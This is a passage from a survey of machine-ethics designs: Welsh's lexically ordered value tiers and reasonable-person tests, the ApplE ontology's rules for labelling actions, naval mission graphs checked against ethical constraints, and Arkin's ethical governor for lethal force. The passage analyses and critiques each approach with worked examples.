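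5. exploration
6. wants

"Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. On the simplest reading of Welsh's proposal, the program scores both options on every tier and compares the scores from the top tier down. It chooses the option with the higher score at the first tier where the scores differ, and ignores the tiers below.

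In the pond example, the milk errand serves a want, while the rescue serves a basic physical need. If the options tie on fairness and autonomy, the rescue ranks higher on the third tier, however much the owner wants the milk.

A single scale lacks this protection. The household robot in the first section scored a fall at −100 and a late coffee at −1, so it would let a child fall to avoid delivering 101 coffees late. Welsh told Bartneck that the ordering should reflect values such as the priority of life over property. He also gave an example that the ordering cannot settle. If one passenger tells a self-driving car to go left and another tells it to go right, the car needs more information before it can give either moral priority.

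In Welsh's system the ordering lies outside the logic. *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* describes a related approach, in which something is obligatory if it is true in all the best ways of satisfying an agent's goals, and the ranking of those ways also lies outside the logic. By contrast, the dyadic logic used to rank Jones's options in the previous section builds the ranking into the meaning of "ought". An external ordering is easier to revise, because the designers can swap two tiers without changing the logic. But a proof that the if-then rules are consistent does not cover decisions that depend on the ordering, so the designers have to check those decisions in some other way.

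### Switch and the surgeon

A robot that followed Asimov's First Law would have no permitted option in the Switch case, because the law forbids both throwing the switch, which harms one person, and doing nothing, which allows five to come to harm.

Welsh described his approach in an earlier interview, *The Good Robot* (Bartneck, 2020). He first asks what information the problem requires. For Switch, the robot needs little more than a value for human life and a value for throwing the switch. Five lives outweigh one, so it throws the switch.

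In a related case, similar to R1's in the previous section, a surgeon can save five patients by killing one person for their organs. The numbers are the same as in Switch, but most people think the surgeon must not do it. Welsh thinks the main difference is risk. He is willing to minimise deaths among people who have all freely assumed a risk, but the surgeon's victim assumed none and was brought into the situation by someone else. Welsh treats Footbridge in the same way. Innocence is hard to define for a robot, so he replaces it with a yes-or-no question: did this person assume the risk?

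Welsh connects assumed risk with fairness, which is the top tier. With made-up scores, the two cases look like this:

| Option | Fairness | Basic physical needs |
|---|---|---|
| Switch: do nothing | 0 | −5 |
| Switch: throw the switch | 0 | −1 |
| Surgeon: do nothing | 0 | −5 |
| Surgeon: kill the patient | −1 | −1 |

In Switch the options tie on fairness, so the number of deaths determines the answer. In the surgeon case the options differ on fairness, which ranks first, so fairness would determine the answer even if the organs could save fifty people.

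The distinction gives the usual answers in the standard cases, but its answers are less convincing when the details change slightly. Suppose the heavy man on the footbridge is a railway worker on shift, who accepted the same dangers as the five workers below. The risk test would then make pushing him as acceptable as throwing the switch, and I doubt many people would agree.

Suppose the person on the side track is a child who has wandered onto the railway. The child has not assumed any risk, so the test forbids throwing the switch, although some people would still throw it to save five. The doctrine of double effect handles both cases without mentioning risk, by distinguishing deaths that are a means from deaths that are a side effect. Welsh could also appeal to Kant's rule against treating people as mere means, which his thesis borrows. That rule would protect the railway worker, but then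 the rule, rather than the assumed risk, would explain the verdict.

Risk also comes in degrees. Discussing a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car, Welsh told Bartneck that he would start to lose sympathy for someone who crossed by a sharp bend or on a fenced motorway. A yes-or-no question cannot record how dangerous the place was or which risk the person accepted. For example, a mountaineer accepts the risk of falling, but not the risk of losing a kidney to a surgeon.

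### Writing the tests first

Welsh checks the system using test-driven development, a software engineering method in which programmers write a test before the code meant to pass it. He defines a set of moral cases with the right answers, then develops "exploratory moral code" until it gives those answers. The chapters of his 2018 book follow the stages of a software project, from requirements and solution design to development, testing and production. By 2020 his design worked on about 70 test cases.

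The right answers are supposed to be those a "reasonable person" would give, a standard courts use when written law doesn't settle a case. Welsh gives the example of a trolley heading for a junction with two monkeys, six Persian cats and an ape on the different branches. No statute specifies which animals to save, so a court would have to ask what a reasonable person would do. In his 2017 chapter, Welsh argues that passing reasonable person tests should be the main design aim, and that designers should draw on several moral theories instead of implementing one.

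This is practical because a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree that the robot should empty the bedpan without agreeing on why. Welsh thinks most moral decisions are like this. He once worked for an Australian politician, and he told Bartneck that about 80% of government bills pass without argument, although people who watch only question time would think politicians fight about everything. He therefore recommends teaching robots what is morally obvious before asking them about contentious cases.

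The tests are limited evidence that the program decides as a reasonable person would. Singh tested whether a program was faithful to Kant, so readers can check the expected answers against what Kant and his commentators wrote. No comparable text sets out the reasonable person's answers. Welsh chose the cases, decided the answers and wrote the code, and he readily accepts that the robot would contain his own moral code. A program can also pass 70 cases because its author adjusted it to fit them. A better test would use new cases, with answers from people who had no part in the design. A fixed set of cases is still useful for maintenance, because the designers can rerun it after every change to see whether a new rule makes the program fail a case it used to pass.

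### Where the tiers come from

Welsh's starting point for his tiers is Derek Parfit's triple theory, which combines consequentialism, Kantian ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To specify what people could reasonably reject, Welsh adds lexical priority and other ideas from Rawls. He also draws on Abraham Maslow's psychology, philosophical work on needs and recent research into what makes people flourish. He calls the result "triple theory ++" and claims only tentative support for it.

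These sources make the list of tiers plausible but do not determine its order. Maslow, for example, put physical needs first, while Welsh lists them third. The test cases can help settle the order of two tiers only where those tiers conflict. If exploration and basic social needs do not conflict in any of the 70 cases, the program will pass them all whichever tier ranks higher.

Welsh's own judgments do not always seem to fit his order. In the 2021 interview with Bartneck, he discussed people who objected to pandemic lockdowns because they valued freedom, and said that letting grandparents die for this was "a bit monstrous". Yet if he lists the tiers in order of priority, autonomy comes before basic physical needs, which presumably include staying alive. He could reply that exposing other people to a disease is unfair, so fairness settles the question before autonomy is considered. This reply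 might well be right, but the verdict then depends heavily on which tier the designer puts a consideration in.

### A small gain against a large loss

Under strict priority, the smallest gain in a higher tier outweighs any loss in a lower one. Suppose a robot is handing out water to a queue on a hot day, and a woman at the back collapses. Serving her out of turn is slightly unfair to everyone in front of her. If fairness ranks highest and the robot counts this as a loss of fairness, it should keep to the queue and serve her last.

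The designers could avoid this by defining fairness so that the person in greatest need goes first. But the fairness score would then have to include physical needs, which were supposed to have their own tier. The designers would also have to decide how much need justifies how long a delay, which is the kind of weighing the tiers were meant to avoid.

Precise scores make the problem worse. If the program measures fairness to three decimal places, two options will hardly ever tie, so the lower tiers will hardly ever matter. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a small unfairness lowers an option's expected score on the top tier. Rough scores help, which may be a point in favour of Welsh's "approximate" utility. If the only scores were "none", "some" and "severe", the unfairness to the queue might round down to "none", and the woman would get her water.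 But the designers would have to choose the cutoffs between scores, and a verdict can depend on that choice.

The six tiers also need a limit on whose needs count. If physical needs always outrank wants, a robot must put a starving child on another continent ahead of its owner's laundry. Welsh raised this problem himself with Bartneck, noting that people who bought a robot to wash their clothes would not be pleased if it went to Africa to rescue children at their expense. He answers that the scope of duties depends on moral relationships, and that a robot servant's duties have a narrower scope than a citizen's. The program must therefore determine whose needs count before it compares them, and the tiers do not include a method for doing so.

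### All things represented

Welsh acknowledges the largest limitation, which is that his method assumes the robot starts with a report containing everything relevant, already in logical form. He calls this "all things represented". He also makes a closed-world assumption, so the program treats anything it cannot establish as false.

The closed-world assumption can change a moral verdict. Suppose the report on a Switch case leaves out whether the person on the side track assumed any risk. The program then infers that the person assumed none, so throwing the switch counts as unfair and the robot lets five people die.

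Welsh does not claim his approach would work in the open world, where, as he told Bartneck, the robot may find a trapeze and a spike instead of a switch and a train line. He thinks the main problem for self-driving cars is sensing, since people largely agree on how to drive and the fatal mistakes come from misclassified objects. He would start with household tasks, things the robot can perceive directly, and consequences in the near future. He expects a complete solution to take 40 or 50 years. He compares the task to finding longitude at sea, which people dismissed as impossible for centuries before navigators had two working methods.

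Welsh argues persuasively that the difficulty lies in knowledge representation. The rule about serving drinks is one line long, while recognising a drunk person is a research problem. But his method does not give the robot a way to build the representation. In the surgeon case, a person did the hardest part by noticing that risk was relevant and adding it to the graph.

### Moral common ground and local settings

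People who disagree about morality will want different links in the graph, but Welsh argues that they disagree less than it seems. The major religions all condemn murder and theft, and he estimates that a country's laws cover a quarter to a third of ethics. In his view, a robot in New Zealand should act in ways that a New Zealand court would accept.

For the rest, he proposes what software companies call localisation. A company that installs a database in Saudi Arabia selects the Arabic interface, and it could select a local moral code in the same way. Settings can also differ from house to house. In Welsh's own kitchen, a robot may cook anything, but in a rabbi's kitchen it must not serve pork or dishes such as oysters Kilpatrick, which combine shellfish with bacon.

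Food is an easy case because the rabbi's rules apply mainly to the rabbi's household. A setting for lockdowns would affect the neighbours too, and it would change the order of the tiers instead of adding a rule beneath them. Deciding who controls that setting is a political question.

Welsh would have robots stay out of moral questions on which people deeply disagree. If a pregnant fifteen-year-old asks a household robot whether she should have an abortion, he suggests that it politely decline to help and tell her to talk to her mother. He told Bartneck that he sees no strong case for fully automating decisions about abortion or euthanasia, since people can take a day or two to decide.

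## ApplE: an ontology of ethics with rules that classify actions

ApplE is a public ontology of applied ethics. It lists abortion, euthanasia and consent among the issues of bioethics and links them to the schools of thought that might resolve them. A robot that declines to advise on abortion needs some record like this that abortion is a moral issue. Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) present ApplE as a general resource for explicit ethical agents in medicine, business, environmental policy and other fields. They also wrote rules that label an action morally right, wrong or grey. They call these labels indicative, and they want ApplE to inform an agent's decisions rather than make them.

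### Theories and events

ApplE has two modules. The ethics module is a taxonomy with Ethics as its top class. Its subclasses include applied ethics, which covers fields such as bioethics and business ethics, and normative ethics, which covers the three families of moral theory. Each family is linked to the kind of fact most central to it. Consequentialism is linked to consequences, deontology to principles, and virtue ethics to the agent's intention, which is used instead of character because character is hard to record.

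The event module describes an event by its time, place and participants. An active agent performs an action, and a passive agent bears its effects. Each consequence of the action has a severity, a utility (good, bad or neutral) and a duration.

Axioms connect these classes. Four of them, with their literal meanings, are:

- Action ⊑ ∃hasConsequence.Consequence: every action has at least one consequence.
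- MorallyRightAction ⊑ ∃upholdsPrinciple.EthicalPrinciple: every morally right action upholds at least one principle.
- EthicalPrinciple ⊑ ∃violatedBy.Action: every principle is violated by at least one action.
- Consequentialism ⊓ Deontology ⊓ Virtue ⊑ ⊥: nothing belongs to all three families of theory at once.

The axiom about right actions works in only one direction. A theft that feeds a hungry family upholds a principle of doing good, but a reasoner cannot infer from this that the theft is right.

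Two of the formulas don't quite match how Aijaz and colleagues explain them. They explain the third as meaning that an action *may* violate a principle, but the formula is stronger. If someone adds a principle that nobody has ever broken, the reasoner will infer that some unnamed action breaks it. They explain the fourth as meaning that the three families have nothing in common, but it allows a theory to belong to two of them. This is probably better, because Parfit's triple theory, which Welsh started from, is both consequentialist and Kantian.

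### What OWL, SWRL and SPARQL do

The axioms are written in OWL 2 DL, the version of the Web Ontology Language restricted to a decidable description logic. A reasoner can draw inferences from them but cannot use them to multiply two numbers.

ApplE uses rules in SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, for arithmetic. A SWRL rule has the form "if all these statements are true, then this one is true", and its variables begin with a question mark. For example, a rule could be that if ?x does ?y, and ?y affects ?z, then ?x has a responsibility towards ?z. The reasoner applies the rule to every matching combination of individuals. OWL and SWRL together are undecidable, so reasoners such as Pellet, which Aijaz and colleagues used, apply the rules only to individuals named in the graph.

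SPARQL is a query language. The user describes a pattern of links, such as "a consequence of something the doctor did", and the database returns everything that fits it. A query can also count its results or add them up.

### The doctor and the thirty tablets

The main example comes from the opioid epidemic in the United States. A doctor prescribes thirty tablets of OxyContin, a powerful opioid, to a teenager who has just had dental surgery. The doctor means well and wants to spare the patient repeated trips to the clinic, but does not fully understand how addictive the drug is. The prescription is also larger than policy allows. The tablets relieve the pain, but the patient becomes addicted.

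In ApplE the story becomes a small graph:

- doctor → *does action* → prescription
- doctor → *has moral intention* → good intention
- prescription → *affects* → patient
- prescription → *has consequence* → pain relief (good, moderate, short-term)
- prescription → *has consequence* → addiction (bad, significant, long-term)
- prescription → *upholds* → beneficence
- prescription → *violates* → nonmaleficence
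- prescription → *violates* → responsibility

Principlism, a standard approach in medical ethics, consists of beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice. Aijaz and colleagues added responsibility. The story describes the pain relief as mild, but the researchers recorded it as moderate in the first version of the ontology.

Much of the moral reasoning is finished by this point, because someone has read the story, decided that the prescription violated nonmaleficence, and entered the link. The person who builds the graph therefore does most of the rule detection, one of the five steps in the first section.

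### Computing the verdict

The published rule contains seventeen conditions, most of which only look up features of the case and their scores. The calculation itself is short:

sum = (severity × utility × duration) + intention + violated principle + upheld principle

If the sum is below zero, the action is morally wrong. The following scores are illustrative:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| severity | mild 1, moderate 2, significant 3 |
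| utility | good 1, neutral 0, bad −1 |
| duration | short-term 1, long-term 2 |
| intention | good 1, neutral 0, bad −1 |
| principle | upheld 1, violated −1 |

For the addiction, the product is 3 × −1 × 2 = −6. Adding the good intention, one violated principle and one upheld principle gives −6 + 1 − 1 + 1 = −5. The prescription is morally wrong, as Aijaz and colleagues also report.

For the pain relief, the product is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, and the sum is 2 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 3. The rule does not apply, because 3 is not below zero.

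These are two separate calculations. The rule has one variable for the consequence and one for the violated principle, and the reasoner tests every combination. Two consequences and two violated principles give four combinations. The two that include the addiction come to −5, and either is enough for the verdict. The pain relief never offsets the addiction because each combination includes only one consequence.

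If the designers added a matching rule that labels an action morally right when the sum is above zero, the reasoner would label the prescription right because of the pain relief and wrong because of the addiction. It would report a contradiction only if the designers had declared the two classes disjoint.

The published rule causes problems even without a mirror image. Suppose a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient's life. The operation upholds beneficence, but suppose the person building the graph also records a violation of nonmaleficence because the surgeon injures the patient. The loss of the leg is bad, significant and long-term, so it scores −5, like the addiction. The rule labels the amputation morally wrong, and the patient's survival, which has a product of 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, does not change that label.

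If the rule tested the sum of all the consequences, the amputation would score 6 − 6 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and would not get the label. The doctor's prescription, with both violated principles included, would score 2 − 6 + 1 − 2 + 1 = −4 and would still be wrong. Both answers seem right to me. But a significant, long-term benefit would then be worth as much as six violated principles. Welsh's tiers are one way to prevent this.

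### When the graph leaves something out

SWRL cannot collect all of an action's consequences and add them up. This limit is connected to the open-world assumption, which OWL and SWRL share. Under this assumption, a statement missing from the graph is unknown, whereas Welsh's closed-world programs treat it as false. The open-world assumption suits the web, where no single database is complete.

The doctor's graph has no link between the prescription and autonomy. A closed-world program would infer from this that the prescription did not violate autonomy. An OWL reasoner infers nothing either way, which is surely more sensible, because the doctor may or may not have warned the patient about addiction.

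The graph may also omit some of an action's consequences, so the reasoner cannot establish that its total is complete. Moral verdicts often need to be defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn them, but the reasoner never withdraws a conclusion. If a hospital clerk records the lost leg in the morning, the reasoner labels the amputation wrong, and the label stays when the clerk records the saved life in the afternoon.

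The open-world assumption also makes it hard to establish that an action is blameless. The published rule applies only to actions that uphold at least one principle and violate at least one. A murder committed for fun upholds no principle, so another rule would have to classify it as wrong. A rule for blameless actions would need the condition "violates no principle", which a reasoner cannot infer just because the graph lists no violations. The designers could state this explicitly, but they would have to do so for every action, including each routine one such as serving a cup of coffee.

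SPARQL offers a way around this. One test question for ApplE is which of the doctor's actions violate no principle. The query uses FILTER NOT EXISTS, which checks only whether the database contains a matching link. It correctly returns nothing, because the graph lists two violations for the prescription. If the graph's builder had forgotten to enter them, the same query would have wrongly returned the prescription. SPARQL could also add up the recorded consequences. If a designer uses queries to reach the verdict, both the totals and the checks for violations depend on how complete the records are.

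### Signs, strangers and weights

In the illustrative scores, only utility can be negative. If a designer reasonably gave a significant harm a severity of −3, the addiction's product would become −3 × −1 × 2 = 6. The worst consequence in the story would then count strongly in the doctor's favour, and making the addiction more severe would improve the score. Severity and duration therefore have to be positive, so that only utility determines the sign of the product.

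As printed, the rule also requires an active agent with an intention and an action with a consequence, but not that the agent did the action. If the patient had developed only a mild, short-term dependence, the sum would be −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the rule would not classify the doctor's action as wrong. But if the same graph also contained an unrelated drug dealer with bad intentions, the reasoner could combine the dealer's intention with the doctor's prescription. The sum would then be −1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −2, and the doctor's action would be classified as wrong. Adding the condition doesAction(?ag, ?a) would fix this.

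*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026), a later paper by the same authors, adds the features instead of multiplying them. Each feature has its own sign and weight, so two bad features can no longer cancel out. The weights depend on the moral theory the user prefers. For example, a consequentialist might give consequences a weight of 0.8 and the other two families 0.1 each.

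It is less clear what the other weights apply to. The ontology pairs intention with virtue ethics and principles with deontology, but the later paper reverses the pairing. Raising the weight on deontology would emphasise principles under the first scheme and intentions under the second, so a user could get opposite verdicts on a well-meaning doctor who breaks the rules.

The paper tests the weighted score on two datasets, one of university applicants and one of loan applicants. Its authors had to decide by hand which column of data represented which moral feature. For the university, they calculated "intention" from the applicant's personal statement and research experience. But in ApplE, intention belongs to whoever performs the action, and the university is the one admitting or rejecting people. They accept that another user might match columns to features differently without being wrong,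 and that serious applications would rely on ethicists to make these choices.

### Grey cases

The third example in the ApplE paper is about development in the Western Ghats, a mountain range in India with rich and unusual wildlife. Farming, mining and roads would bring jobs and better living standards but would also destroy habitats, perhaps permanently. On an anthropocentric view, which puts human interests first, development upholds beneficence towards people. It also violates nonmaleficence towards the environment. The experts who advised the project considered the case morally grey.

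An action is grey only if its good and bad consequences balance exactly, the principles it upholds and violates also balance exactly, and the intention is neutral. Aijaz and colleagues admit in a footnote that this rule may be too rigid, because it could exclude cases where one side is only slightly better. They expect the rules to work best when one side clearly outweighs the other.

This restriction is serious because people seldom need a computer to judge clear cases, although a robot might. Scores are whole numbers, so rating a consequence as moderate instead of mild could make the one-point difference between "grey" and "wrong".

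The 2026 paper on moral shortfall replaces the exact balance with a band around zero. The designers set a default width, which is narrower in fields with settled guidelines, such as medicine, and wider in fields without them. The program then adds the standard deviation of the weighted features, so the band widens as the features diverge. They diverge in the doctor's case, where a good intention accompanies a bad outcome, so a wide enough band would make the original paper's clearest example a grey one.

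For difficult cases, the ApplE paper suggests combining the ontology with a program that learns or one that reasons from past cases. *Bridging Ethics and AI* (Aijaz, 2024) describes a program of the second kind, which looks up similar cases among 10,000 Reddit posts. If six of the ten most similar cases treated prescribing an addictive painkiller as unethical, the program would reach the same verdict and could cite those six as its reason. However, the ApplE paper criticises the Moral Machine project because crowd-sourced data "does not reliably reflect practical ethical reasoning", and this objection seems to apply to Reddit posts too.

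*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of ApplE's three authors, moves further from single verdicts. It argues that a score or a yes-or-no answer explains too little. Its program reads a description of a case and estimates how far consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology each account for the decision, as three numbers that add up to 1. The paper reports an accuracy of 88.89% on a benchmark of 450 cases, some of which a language model helped to write. That figure measures how often the program identified the right theory, not whether it can tell if a decision was right, such as the doctor's decision about the tablets.

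### What the evaluation tested

Aijaz and colleagues mainly evaluated how well ApplE was engineered as an ontology. The HermiT reasoner found no contradictions and no classes that could never have members. OOPS!, a tool that scans ontologies for common design mistakes, found none. An applied ethicist outlined the classes at the start and later helped model the opioid case.

They also used competency questions, which an ontology should be able to answer if it contains the right information. The text mentions twenty, and the appendix lists thirty. Some are about ethics in general, such as which philosophy might resolve the issue of deforestation (deep ecology). Others are about the opioid case, such as what resulted from the doctor's action (addiction and pain relief). All the queries returned the expected answers, so the information is in the graph and people can retrieve it.

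The paper tests the moral verdicts much less thoroughly, using three scenarios, one for each label: the doctor (wrong), the Western Ghats (grey) and Microsoft's programme for hiring autistic people (right). Each story comes with its verdict. The text states that the doctor was at fault and that the hiring programme was right, and the people who built the graphs knew this when they chose the entries. The matching labels show that the rules can reproduce a verdict from a suitable graph, but not that they would find the verdict in a new case.

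A stronger test would have several people build graphs from the same unlabelled stories. If the rules gave different verdicts on their graphs, those verdicts would reflect the builders' opinions. A second test would change one fact at a time, such as making the addiction brief or removing the good intention, and compare the results with the judgments of ethicists who had not worked on ApplE. The rule as printed fails two tests of this kind, the amputation and the drug dealer.

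A robot would also need to weigh risks and compare alternatives, which the scenarios did not require. The doctor's graph records an addiction that has already happened, but a robot deciding whether to hand over the tablets faces only a risk of addiction. ApplE gives consequences a severity, a utility and a duration, but not a probability. The robot would also have alternatives, such as giving ten tablets or a weaker drug. If the rule labelled all of them wrong, the labels would not help the robot choose the least bad one, although the underlying sums might.

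*A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (Debellis, 2019) describes an earlier ontology that covers far more cases. It represents 40 scenarios from philosophy, psychology and biology, including the trolley problem. It is based on the hypothesis that people are born with a moral faculty, similar to the innate language faculty that Noam Chomsky proposed. The ontology includes choices made under the golden rule, utilitarianism and Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgment to several basic concerns, such as care and fairness. It also models agents' plans and their beliefs about each other's minds.

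Aijaz and colleagues consider Debellis's ontology the closest work to their own but object that it leaves out the context needed to apply a theory in practice. Debellis mainly wants to describe how human morality works, while ApplE is meant to help a machine assess an action. Debellis offers the 40 scenarios as evidence that the ontology can represent many different cases. Connecting it to AI agents was still a plan.

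Debellis also found that utilitarianism seems obvious until someone has to formalise what it maximises. ApplE's designers faced a similar difficulty with their rule, because they had to specify whether "consequence" meant one effect of the prescription or all of them.

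## Unmanned vehicle missions checked against ethical constraints

ApplE's rules label a prescription that a doctor has already written. The Ethical Control project at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, has to catch mistakes earlier, because an unmanned submarine may be out of contact with its commander for much of a mission. People write the vehicle's orders as a graph of tasks and check the graph against an ontology before launch. During the mission, the vehicle's software is supposed to detect when the vehicle is about to violate an ethical constraint.

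The project's designers want a robot's orders to work like a sailor's. Sailors already deal with moral problems by following orders that comply with the law of armed conflict and with their rules of engagement, which specify when and how they may use force. The designers do not give the vehicle a moral theory. Lucas (2013), an ethicist at the school, argues that machines should work reliably, safely and within international law, and that this is far more feasible than giving them something like human moral cognition.

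### Why two outcomes were not enough

The design grew out of two underwater vehicles. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes the first, Phoenix, which in the mid-1990s used a logic program to do the job of a submarine commander. The program worked at sea, but the researchers concluded that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for what follows each one. They could then check every possible outcome and confirm that the missions did what they intended.

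The software copies a submarine's chain of command. The lowest level moves the rudder, the middle level carries out tasks such as searching an area, and the top level chooses the next task. The top level tracks only which task is running and how it ended, so its decisions are easy to check.

Neither Phoenix nor Aries had ethical constraints. When the researchers set out to add them in the early 2010s, "success" and "failure" no longer covered everything. Suppose a vehicle has orders to search a second area if its search of the first one fails. If it is about to break a safety rule and the program counts this as a failed search, it will go on to the second area and may break the same rule there. The researchers therefore gave each task three possible outcomes:

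- **Success:** the vehicle has completed the task.
- **Failure:** the vehicle cannot complete the task. An engine that doesn't start at the first attempt is not yet a failure, because the task is still under way.
- **Constraint:** the vehicle recognises that it is about to violate a constraint. Later versions call this outcome an "exception" and also use it for unexpected problems.

If Q is the set of tasks and F the set of final ones, the orders amount to a function

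δ: (Q \ F) × {success, failure, constraint} → Q

which gives the next task for every combination of an unfinished task and an outcome. Designers write the orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured text format. People can read it, and other programs can translate it into robot code or into the links of an ontology.

### A search-and-sample mission

One of the project's example missions has five goals:

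| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2. Take a sample from Area A | go to 3 | go to 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | go to 4 | go to 4 |
| 4. Meet vehicle 2 in Area C | go to 5 | go to 5 |
| 5. Return for recovery | mission complete | abort |

The constraints include these:

- Throughout the mission, the vehicle must navigate accurately, have working safety equipment and be able to detect ships within 5,000 metres.
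- During goals 1 to 3, all mission systems must work.
- During goals 1 to 4, the vehicle must stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.
- The vehicle must keep at least 1,000 metres away from any ship it detects.

To test the orders, a person played the part of the vehicle and typed in the outcome of each task the program announced. When every task succeeded, the program went through all five goals in order and reported the mission complete.

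In another run, the tester typed "constraint" during the search of Area A. The program skipped the sample and Area B and went straight to the meeting in Area C. This makes sense if, for example, the vehicle's sampler has broken, because the constraint on mission systems covers only goals 1 to 3. The vehicle can still meet its partner and go home.

The tester then typed "constraint" for the meeting, so the program ordered the vehicle back to base. After a third "constraint" on the way back, it aborted the mission. A real vehicle could go through this sequence if its navigation drifted out of limits. Every task requires accurate navigation, so the vehicle would give up each one in turn, including the trip home. The designers also have to specify whether a submarine that aborts its mission should surface, stay put or call for help.

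### Finding missing and forbidden branches

A later mission has a final task for each kind of ending. In *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases*, Brutzman and McGhee (2019) set out orders for an unmanned aircraft or boat that helps a ship rescue someone from the water. A conversion program turns the orders into links such as "Goal 1 → *has next on success* → Goal 2". A SPARQL query published by the Naval Postgraduate School then lists every branch:

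| Goal | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 2. Go to the sailor's best-known position | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3. Search for the sailor | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4. Track the sailor until safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6. Halt and prepare for recovery | | | |
| 7. Halt and deploy a recovery beacon | | | |
| 8. Halt and await further orders | | | |

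The query marks the three kinds of branch as optional, so a goal stays in the results even if it lacks any of them. Goals 6 to 8 are final, so their branch cells should be blank. If the exception cell for goal 3 were blank, the vehicle would have no instruction for an imminent violation during the search, and the table would show the gap. Designers could also write a query that returns only non-final goals without an exception branch.

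The table allows 29 different sequences of outcomes, few enough for a person to check by hand. In 2020, the programmer Jon Cefalu demonstrated a Python program that tries every variation of larger missions and detects loops.

A reasoner can find forbidden branches. The ontology includes a rule that no goal may immediately follow itself. In *Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions*, Blais and Brutzman (2020) loaded a mission about pirates attacking a merchant ship, and the reasoner found two goals that broke this rule. The researchers then corrected both mistakes, which their other checks had missed.

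Reasoners are worse at finding missing branches because of the open-world assumption, which also caused trouble for ApplE. Given a rule that every unfinished goal has an exception branch, an OWL reasoner would infer that goal 3 leads to some unnamed goal instead of reporting a gap. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues describe this problem in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022). They also describe a related problem. OWL allows two names to refer to the same thing, so if a mission may have only one starting goal and someone enters two, the reasoner may conclude that they are the same goal. They were exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data has the required form, as a way around both problems.

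The ontology also records which tasks a vehicle *can execute* and which constraints it *can identify*. Before launch, a program can therefore reject a vehicle that cannot detect ships if the mission requires avoiding them.

The three mission queries on the Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, only list a mission's branches, find its starting goal and look for goals that follow themselves. Checking that a mission contains the ethical constraints it needs is still future work.

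This gap matters in the project's hardest scenario, in which an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. Under one set of orders, a swarm of robots detects the signals and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. Under the other, the robots first try to classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and a human must authorise lethal force. The human does not authorise it, so the robots report the threat and look for the real attacker. Yet the orders that lead to the war crime could pass all three queries, which test only the structure of the graph. The designers wrote both endings, so the scenario illustrates why they want a human check but does not measure how often a human would recognise the deception.

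Phoenix and Aries ran real missions without the constraints, which have not yet been tested at sea in a comparable way. Brutzman and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had run Sailor Overboard in simulation, with a person supplying the outcomes, and that all the example missions still needed full demonstrations. They also proposed four levels of qualification for vehicles, ranging from rescues close to the ship to using lethal force against a deceptive enemy. The project page lists certification through field experiments among the next steps.

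### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, instead put the check between the program that proposes an action and the motors or weapons that would carry it out. He called it an *ethical governor*, after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. The US Army Research Office funded the work.

Whenever the robot proposes lethal force, the governor goes through several steps:

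1. It turns sensor data, maps and mission information into statements such as "the target is an enemy convoy" and "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks the obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If none applies, it also blocks the attack.
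4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep harm to civilians acceptably low for a target of that importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

With prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ and obligations O₁ to Oₙ, an attack reaches the fourth step only if

¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

is true. For lethal force, the absence of a prohibition is therefore not enough, because somebody must also have ordered the attack.

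Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated aircraft, which they programmed to attack every enemy it recognised so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one test, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. It had permission to attack in that zone, but the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The governor then reported the reason, and the aircraft resumed its mission.

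In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The mission settings allowed limited harm to civilians, so the governor approved the attack.

That verdict depends on the order of the search. The algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if it finds no acceptable position for the first. In the test's made-up figures, the bomb could harm civilians within 2,000 feet and had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy. A missile the aircraft also carried could harm them within 20 feet and had a 20% chance. Because the algorithm found an acceptable position for the bomb, it did not check whether the missile would spare the taxi. It therefore minimised civilian deaths only across the bomb's release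 positions, not across all the available attacks.

The governor can be added to many existing robots, while the naval method requires people to write the mission in a particular form. However, the naval orders specify what the vehicle should do after it gives up a task, and people can trace every sequence in advance, which nobody could do for all the situations in which a governor might have to decide. GRACE, described later, applies a similar filter to learned behaviour.

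The governor was still a prototype, and Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use it. Arkin told Weng in an interview that his group had also developed a version for health care, which helps manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver.

### Who is a civilian, and who is responsible?

The main objection to both systems is that applying the rules is easier than identifying whom they cover. A program can apply "do not attack civilians" without error and still kill civilians if its sensors classify them as soldiers.

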